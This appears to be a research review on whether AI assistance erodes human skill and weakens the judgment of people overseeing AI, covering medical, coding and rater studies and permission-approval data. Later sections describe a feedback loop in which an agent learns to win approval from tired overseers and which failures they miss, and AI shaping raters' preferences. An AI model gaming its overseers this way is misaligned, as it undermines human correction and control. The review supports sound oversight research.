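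Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. But operators who no longer run a plant by hand lose the practice they need to take over. They also have to step in when the plant is already behaving strangely, which takes more skill than running it normally. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Operators of more reliable systems get less practice, so they need more training.

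Whether this argument applies to an AI overseer depends on when she sees the machine's verdict. If she reads each case and reaches a verdict first, she practices her own judgment on every case, but if she starts by looking for errors in the machine's verdict, she rarely has to work out an answer from scratch.

### Lost skill, missing skill and less effort

A person who does badly without AI may have lost a skill, may never have acquired it, or may be trying less hard. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the first *deskilling* and the second *never-skilling*. It adds *mis-skilling*, which means learning the machine's mistakes as if they were correct. Something similar happens when a reviewer comes to share a machine's standards.

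A low score on a test taken without AI could mean that someone is trying less hard, has lost the skill, or never had it. People who are trying less hard can recover at once if the result matters enough to them, but those who have lost the skill need practice, and those who never had it need teaching. To interpret the score, we need to know whether people could do the task before, how long they used AI, and whether they had a reason to try.

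*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a fairly clear case of lost skill. A group of accountants had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. After they lost it, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team found that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system didn't use AI, and ten years is much longer than most people have worked with current AI models. The minor-league umpires who did worse after a season of machine-made calls may be another case, although lack of practice didn't fully explain their decline.

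### Colonoscopies in Poland

The most widely cited evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can help by marking suspected growths on the live video.

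Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI system in late 2021. It then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those the same doctors performed in the three months after, on days when it was off. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

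Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

Comparing doctors with themselves prevents differences in talent from distorting the result. But anything else that changed when the AI arrived could also have caused the drop, and the study had no centers without AI for comparison. Workload, for example, rose sharply. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 procedures in the second period, counting those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*,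 suggested that the doctors might have had less time or been more tired. The researchers couldn't check whether the doctors had hurried, because they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

The results from days with AI don't show whether doctors lost skill. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures on those days, which is also below the original 28.4%, though chance could explain that difference. Tiredness or a change in patients would lower the rate on days with and without AI, but so would a loss of skill if the AI only partly made up for it.

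The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the overall drop. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates also fell furthest at centers that started high. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

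Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that people with decades of experience could lose skill in three months and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's marker might keep waiting for it when the AI is off.

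In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favorable reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors may focus less on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about what they find. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors said their study was designed to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

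### Colonoscopies in Norway

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens after AI is removed. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. When the trial began, seven of the doctors had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had performed more. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.

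The researchers had expected the AI to teach the doctors something that would last. They measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is related to the adenoma detection rate but doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue. The rates in the two countries are therefore not directly comparable, but the changes within each row are informative:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
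|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group's odds of finding a polyp differed significantly from its original odds. After adjusting for differences between doctors, the odds were 1.03 times the original odds for the less experienced group (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 times for the experienced group (0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in Poland was about 0.7, below both intervals, so a loss that large probably didn't persist among the Norwegian doctors, but a smaller one could have.

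The trial is weaker evidence about trainees than its size suggests. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced ones performed their final-phase colonoscopies an average of about 17 months after their first-phase ones. Trainees normally improve in that time, so an unchanged rate might mean that the AI kept them from learning. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

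Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies also addressed different questions. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If both results are right, AI may weaken unaided performance only while people keep using it. That would be reassuring for a hospital that stops using AI, but less so for one that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, because they must do so while still using it.

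### Learning to program with an assistant

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills that their older colleagues risk losing. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could produce the complete, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

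The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need when overseeing AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the engineers without AI learned this skill by making and having to fix more mistakes.

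Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how the engineers used the assistant. Twelve relied on it to write or repair their code. They fell into three patterns of use, and the average score for each pattern was below 40%. Another twelve asked it about concepts or had it explain the code it wrote, and the average for each pattern in this group was 65% or more. But the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

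Participants took the quiz right after the task, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, notes that the results may not predict how skills develop over months. The assistant only answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents that write code without being prompted for each step. Future trials may struggle to find people who will work without AI. In an early pilot for this study, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

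### Answers and hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial that compared two AI assistants built on the same model. Some students used a chatbot that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutor that gave hints designed with teachers' input and avoided giving away the solution. A third group practiced with textbooks and notes. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school, with four 90-minute sessions.

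According to Fan's (2026) summary in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, the ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam that followed, which students took without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had never had AI. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch".

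The tutor avoided the harm, but it didn't make students detectably better at mathematics, despite their much higher practice scores. A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought both tools were teaching a great deal. An employer could make the same mistake by judging its reviewers only on their AI-assisted work.

Other trials have found gains. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which people with access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later unaided test than those without it. Most of the gain remained after a week. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. In this trial too, participants chose how to use the AI.

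### Giving up sooner

People can also do worse without AI because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured how many problems people solved and how many they skipped in three experiments with 1,222 participants.

The best designed of the arithmetic experiments gave people three easy fraction problems, then 11 practice problems and a three-problem final test. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar during practice and lost it without warning before the test. They solved 71% of the test problems, compared with 77% for people who never had the AI. An earlier version found a larger gap (57% against 74%), but its screening probably excluded more weak participants from the group without AI, because weak participants in the other group could use the AI to pass.

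In the better experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like people without AI. The groups had performed similarly on the first three problems, so ability is less likely to explain the difference, but motivation still could.

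Adults don't forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes, so this isn't deskilling in the usual sense. Liu and colleagues think the AI led people to expect immediate answers. Participants without AI had also just worked through 11 problems by themselves, so they were better warmed up. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, and professionals whose decisions have consequences might try harder than these participants did.

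*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study closer to an overseer's work, in which people checked claims with AI help over several weeks. The AI made them more accurate while they used it. But their accuracy before they received help didn't detectably improve from session to session, and their accuracy on new claims right after using the AI declined over the weeks.

People may not notice when working with AI hasn't improved their own skills. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a game with or without AI help and then played it alone. Those who had received help did not reliably do better when playing alone, but they rated their own success higher. Employers who ask reviewers whether they could still do the job without AI should therefore be cautious about the answers.

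### Bad advice on the screen

Automation bias can produce a wrong decision even when a person's skills are intact. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment in which 758 consultants did realistic business tasks, some with AI help and some without. The researchers chose 18 tasks that the AI could do well and one that it couldn't. On the 18, consultants with AI worked faster and produced better answers. On the remaining task, they were 19% less likely to reach the correct solution than consultants working alone.

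Consultants working alone often solved the problem, so the AI apparently led others with similar training away from an answer they could have found. Those others would probably have done better without it. Removing the AI wouldn't have helped the programmers who had never learned to find errors in Trio code. An overseer can both lack the necessary skill and be misled by the AI, because someone who can't work out the answer has little reason to doubt the one on her screen.

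Knowing about AI doesn't reliably prevent people from deferring to it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial in which doctors with training in AI still followed a language model's wrong advice. Sánchez also stresses that evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, while some of the benefits are well established. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. A hospital could reasonably accept some deference for results like these if it has another way to find the cancers the AI misses.

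### When people learn from machines

The board game Go provides some of the best evidence that machines can improve human judgment. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to estimate how much each of 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021 helped or hurt the player's chances. The quality of players' moves rose markedly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, even though professionals had already studied the game for centuries. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these tended to be better than the new moves players tried before AlphaGo.

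Professionals make these moves without AI help, so their own ability has improved. Between games they study with programs and compare their choices with the program's, then they play opponents without help. This gives them far more unaided practice than a reviewer gets from approving outputs all day.

Better players may still depend on the machine, though. Shin and colleagues' measure would rate a player more highly for copying a program's mistakes as well as its insights. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that such mistakes exist. They trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it found a way of surrounding stones that KataGo consistently misjudged. Human experts could then use this method to beat KataGo. Professionals had improved by studying strong programs for years, but they had not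 learned of this flaw by doing so.

Workers can also learn from AI on the job. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies. The assistant raised problems solved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among newer and less skilled agents. When it went down, agents who had been using it kept some of the improvement. They could see how customers responded to each suggestion, which may have helped them learn which ones worked. However, the outages were not a planned experiment, and the study covered only one firm.

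Purpose-built tutors can also teach well. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cites a randomized trial by Kestin and colleagues in which college physics students learned more in the short term from an AI tutor than from active-learning classes. Across these studies, people generally seem to learn more when they attempt the work themselves and use AI to understand or correct it. Fan considers this explanation strong but unproven, because the experiments assigned people different kinds of AI but didn't control how much thinking they did.

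### From assistance to scoring

In all of these studies, the machine helped people with a task, and nobody rewarded them for agreeing with it. The studies therefore can't show whether an agreement metric weakens judgment, or whether adding one does more harm than the machine's help alone.

A metric could plausibly lead to the same losses by discouraging practice. A reviewer who earns more for agreeing has little reason to work out her own answer first. If she stops doing so, she is in much the same position as the students who copied from the chatbot. The trials on assistance support the claim that people learn less when they do less of the thinking. There is much less evidence that metrics lead people to do less of it.

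The closest test is a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which varied the cost of requesting help from a simulated AI. Participants requested more help when it cost less, so incentives did change how much they relied on the AI. Those who requested help also did worse once it was no longer available. But people who found the puzzles difficult may have requested more help, and they would have done worse anyway. The incentive also applied to requesting help, not to agreeing with the AI.

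A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to four groups. Two would see an AI's output as they worked and two would not. In each pair, one group would earn a bonus for agreeing with the AI and the other would receive a fixed wage. After several months, all four groups would judge new cases with the output hidden, and would be paid for correct answers so that everyone had a reason to try. If reviewers who had seen the output did worse after earning the bonus than after earning a fixed wage, the metric would have harmed their judgment beyond any harm from the assistance itself. Comparing the two groups that had not seen the output would show whether scoring alone can change judgment. The new cases should include some that the AI gets wrong, to show whether reviewers had adopted its mistakes.

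An employer could run a simpler version without changing anyone's software. If all its offices already use the same AI, it could introduce an agreement target in a randomly chosen half of them and give reviewers in every office the same blind test before the change and a year after. Reviewers in both groups would have the same AI assistance, so a larger drop in test scores at the offices with the target would suggest that the target caused the difference.

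## Is this happening to the people who oversee AI systems?

Nobody seems to have published such a trial on people who oversee AI. The direct evidence comes from surveys, usage records and a few experiments. Most of it concerns programmers, because their tools log what they approve, and much less concerns raters. For reviewers of single decisions, the best evidence is still the accounts of naviHealth's coordinators and the study of child-welfare call workers. Nobody seems to have measured whether outside evaluators' judgment changes.

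### How raters are scored

A company that buys ratings of AI answers usually can't tell whether a given rating is right, so it scores the rater in other ways. For example, it can mix in test questions whose answers it already has. A rater improves her score by becoming more accurate if those answers are ground truth, such as whether a program runs, as umpires did under the cameras, but by learning what the designers like if the answers are only their opinions. In both cases, she may learn to recognize the test questions and save her effort for them.

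A company can also score each rater by whether she matches a randomly chosen colleague. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. If her colleagues report honestly, a rater who prefers B will match 30% of the time if she says so and 70% of the time if she reports A. If everyone in the minority works this out and reports A, the company will record unanimous support for A.

This would distort the reward model, which typically gives each answer a score so that the chance of a rater preferring A is

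1 / (1 + e^(−g))

where g is A's score minus B's. An honest 70–30 split gives a gap of about 0.85. If enough of the minority conform to make it 97–3, the gap is about 3.5, and training will push the language model toward answers like A much harder. Yet nobody's private opinion has changed. On some crowd-work platforms the pressure is stronger, because a client can refuse to pay for answers that depart from its instructions.

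Speed is the third common measure. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The union campaigns for these workers, so the survey is better evidence that the pressure exists than of how common it is. A rater who has five minutes to judge an answer with ten factual claims can't check them all, and may judge the answer by its length and tone instead.

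Raters may also have to judge subjects they don't understand. Contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models could once skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as a specialized cardiology question. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports that the contracting firm GlobalLogic removed this option in December 2024. It told raters to assess the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. Android Authority quotes Google's reply that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. Inaccurate ratings could still mislead Google about whether a model had improved, unless it excludes ratings with such notes.

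Some raters use AI to make their judgments for them. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by 404 Media that multiple contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. It is unclear how many others did this without getting caught. An agreement metric might not expose them, because raters who copy from similar models will tend to agree with each other.

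These reports describe pressure on raters and changes in their conduct, but none compares a rater's private judgments before and after months of scoring.

### People who know an AI is learning from them

Raters may also change their answers because they know what the answers will be used for. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool tested this in 2024 with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and, if the other refuses, neither gets anything. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6. People who believed their decisions would train an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when it cost them money.

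An AI trained on these decisions would learn from people who were behaving unusually. That may suit a developer who wants a fair system, but not one who wants to predict how people normally bargain.

The participants kept insisting on fairness after the researchers told them their decisions no longer trained an AI. Models of strategic classification instead predict that people return to their usual behavior once the reason for changing it is gone. Habit is one explanation, and it could also make a rater keep giving the expected answer after her employer drops an agreement metric. But nobody scored these participants, and the researchers didn't ask about their motives. Kool thought the experiment might only have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

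### Approving an agent's actions

There is direct evidence of how often people who approve an agent's actions miss a dangerous one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before it took certain actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of poor review by itself, because most requests are harmless. If one in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

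Anthropic therefore had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode, a classifier that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

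| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row shows how well these testers would have worked as a check on the classifier. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that it missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it caught. Their errors overlapped with the classifier's a little more than expected by chance, probably because some commands were harder for both to recognize. But the main problem was that the testers missed so many commands of every kind.

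Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain a decline within one session, but deskilling happens too slowly to cause one. An agreement metric can't explain it either, since nothing suggests that anyone rewarded the testers for approving commands.

Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, and there are reasons to be cautious about them. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where a destroyed file would have mattered to them. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this test, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

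Its data from real use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

Many users had already stopped approving each action. By Anthropic's count, 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

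### Declining care or better supervision?

Experienced users skip more of these approvals than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures from February 2026. As users gained experience, the share of sessions in which they approved everything automatically rose from 20% to over 40%, and the share of turns in which they interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%.

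Experienced users may have grown careless, but Anthropic thinks they supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this view, but experienced users also set more ambitious tasks, which give them more to interrupt. And people who kept using the tool may always have differed from those who gave it up.

Other data suggest that people who delegate more aren't necessarily supervising badly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A typical prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Users with at least intermediate expertise had verified successes in 28% to 33% of sessions, compared with 15% for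 novices.

But the classifier judged expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected Claude, so its expertise rating was partly a measure of good supervision. A session counted as successful if it accomplished the task, with evidence such as passing tests, so a successful session could still leave a security flaw in the code.

*SWE-chat* (2026) collected real sessions with coding agents. Users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to the agent's response after about 46% of prompts. They objected about as often when the agent wrote all the code, yet those sessions introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. Users who often object may be insisting on the features they want while still overlooking security.

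Developers' accounts fit both interpretations. Wu and colleagues found that developers who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. But when the researchers asked what would lead developers to grant agents more autonomy, 59% of the responses were requests for agents with firm limits, visible actions or changes that users could undo. One developer wanted to control what an agent could access or delete "without having to supervise every action." A developer who sets such limits and stops reading every request may be using her attention sensibly.

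The right interpretation probably depends on the risk. A user can interrupt an agent that spends ten minutes building the wrong feature, but not one that deletes a database in a second. Researchers could test this by planting both kinds of fault in the sessions of new and experienced users, then counting how many each group stopped before they caused damage.

### Code review when output doubles

Programmers also oversee AI by reviewing code before it joins a shared project. In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then the number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but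 the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

This may be the closest documented case of a productivity metric reducing oversight of AI. The goal counted completed changes, so reviewing a colleague's code added nothing to an engineer's own total. But the metric may not have been the main cause. Output hardly changed when the company announced the goal, but rose as individual developers adopted AI and gained experience with it. An equally large increase in AI-written code might have overwhelmed the reviewers even without a target.

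The figures also don't show that reviewers' judgment got worse. Reviewers seem to have run out of time, since they wrote about as many comments as before. Changes that the company labeled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain.

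Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 completed code changes per quarter. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes that did. By June 2026, human comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. The drop in both groups suggests that greater trust in AI wasn't the only cause, although some of the second group may have been AI-written code that left no trace.

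People may work harder when they review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-written changes get no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most open-source changes made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review, perhaps because many were simple fixes.

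*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that using AI for review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up. One developer in the study sometimes used an AI's comment only to find the relevant place in the code, then reached their own conclusion. This keeps the reviewer's judgment of that code independent, but a reviewer who checks only the code the AI flags will miss problems elsewhere.

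### Criteria that change during grading

A rushed reviewer can become careful again when her workload falls, but a change in her standards might last longer. One small study observed standards changing as people graded AI outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners who work with language models to try EvalGen, a tool for building automated graders. The user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool picks the graders that best match those marks.

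The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to revise those criteria. Some changed grades they had already given. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing what a model produces.

Criteria drift can improve or weaken a person's judgment. Someone grading summaries may notice that the model invents dates, a problem she couldn't have anticipated, and add a rule against it. But she may also see so many padded introductions that she stops marking them down. Her standard has then shifted toward what the model usually produces, and the tool will choose automated graders that share that standard.

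An employer could tell these changes apart by giving some of the outputs to a colleague who knows the purpose of the task but hasn't seen the model's work. The colleague should object to the invented dates once someone points them out, and would probably still object to the padding. The study didn't make this comparison. Its participants also spent only a short time on one assigned task, so it can't show how years of grading would affect graders.

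### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's argument

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the strongest claim about overseers' decline, that "oversight degrades the overseer." They extend Bainbridge's argument about automated plants to AI agents, which produce plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can read them.

Their position paper takes its evidence from other people's research: studies of lost skill in other fields, experiments on automation bias, developers' complaints about tedious approvals, and early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. The most relevant study it cites found that experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but the developers may have taken similar ones with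 colleagues' code. None of this research tracks how people's ability to oversee agents changes over months of doing so.

They recommend that developers treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the capability of agents. This recommendation doesn't depend on proof that overseers' judgment has declined, because people who refuse only 13.6% of dangerous commands need better support whether or not they were once good at spotting them.

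Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The reply is reasonable, but users' move from approving steps to interrupting agents could be an early sign of the adaptation they doubt.

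Another objection is that better-aligned models will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that developers often align models by training them on human preferences, so this training relies on the same judgment that may be getting worse.

### When adapted judgments become training data

This reliance could create a feedback loop, which Mitchell and colleagues describe roughly as follows:

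1. A tired overseer approves a plan because the explanation reads well.
2. The developer counts her approval as a success and trains the agent on it.
3. The agent produces more confident summaries and simpler plans, since these win approval.
4. Such plans are harder to question, so the next overseer approves more readily.

This could happen without anyone intending it, and without the agent understanding that it is exploiting anyone. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as potential and don't measure it. They also warn that a model could learn which failures overseers are likely to miss.

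Glickman and Sharot tested parts of such a loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and they chose "sad" about 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time. A classifier can magnify a slight bias because, when a case is ambiguous, its best guess is the slightly more common label. When new participants worked with the biased AI, their share of "sad" answers rose from about 50% to about 56%. Interacting with the AI increased people's bias more than interacting with other people did.

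A simple model shows when such a loop would keep growing. Let h be the raters' bias, a the factor by which training multiplies it, and w the fraction of the distance that raters then move toward the model. After one round, their bias is

h × (1 + w(a − 1))

If training doubles the bias (a = 2) and raters move a quarter of the way toward the model (w = 0.25), the bias grows by 25% per round, at least while it is small. If training only reproduces the bias (a = 1), it stays the same. If developers correct the model against ground truth and bring a below 1, it shrinks. The experiment supports both halves of the loop, but its participants were judging faces, not checking an AI's work as a job. Commercial developers also filter their data and combine it with other sources, so their values of a and w could be very different.

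The loop raises a further problem if it changes what raters want as well as how accurately they judge. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose preferences depend partly on what the AI does. Suppose a reviewer gives careful explanations 8 out of 10 and confident summaries 6, but after three confident summaries she gets used to them and starts giving them 10. Over ten outputs, an AI that always explains carefully earns 80 points, while one that always gives confident summaries earns 88 (18 for the first three and 70 for the rest). Training on her ratings therefore favors the AI that changes her standards, although it would have earned only 60 by her original ones.

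Developers could avoid this by holding the AI to her original standards, but they would then ignore anything she had learned since, such as the grader's new rule against invented dates. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the AI's goal and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious. Developers don't face this choice where they have ground truth. For example, whether a command deletes the wrong files doesn't depend on the reviewer's preferences.

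## Which working practices keep overseers' judgment independent?

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that begins when a tired overseer approves a plan because its explanation reads well. If she had to record her own verdict before seeing the explanation, she could compare the two. Employers could adopt this and several other practices, though most of the evidence about them comes from crime laboratories, airports and hospitals.

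### Judging first

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official inquiry found that the examiners' reasoning was partly circular, because after seeing Mayfield's clear print they found details in the blurred one that resembled it. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory then put more emphasis on working in one direction, from the crime-scene print to the suspect's, partly because of these findings.

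In linear sequential unmasking, an examiner studies the crime scene evidence before seeing anything from the suspect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert who examines the disputed document first and the suspect's handwriting afterward. An expanded version also sets the order for the other information the expert needs, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Someone checking an AI's marks would read the student's answer first, then the AI's mark, and finally the AI's argument for that mark.

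Judging first is a remedy for automation bias, but not for lost skill or for standards that have already shifted toward the machine's.

Designers of software have tried similar ideas under the name *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared at once. In the forcing versions, people had to decide first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. They picked the right ingredient this often:

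| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Ordinary AI advice | 56% | 8% |
| AI advice with forcing | 57% | 27% |

The three forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, with no detectable loss overall. But people with no AI still did far better on those questions. The figures combine all three designs, so they are only indirect evidence about deciding before seeing the AI's answer. People who trusted and liked the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an employer who lets staff choose the most pleasant interface may get the least careful reviewing.

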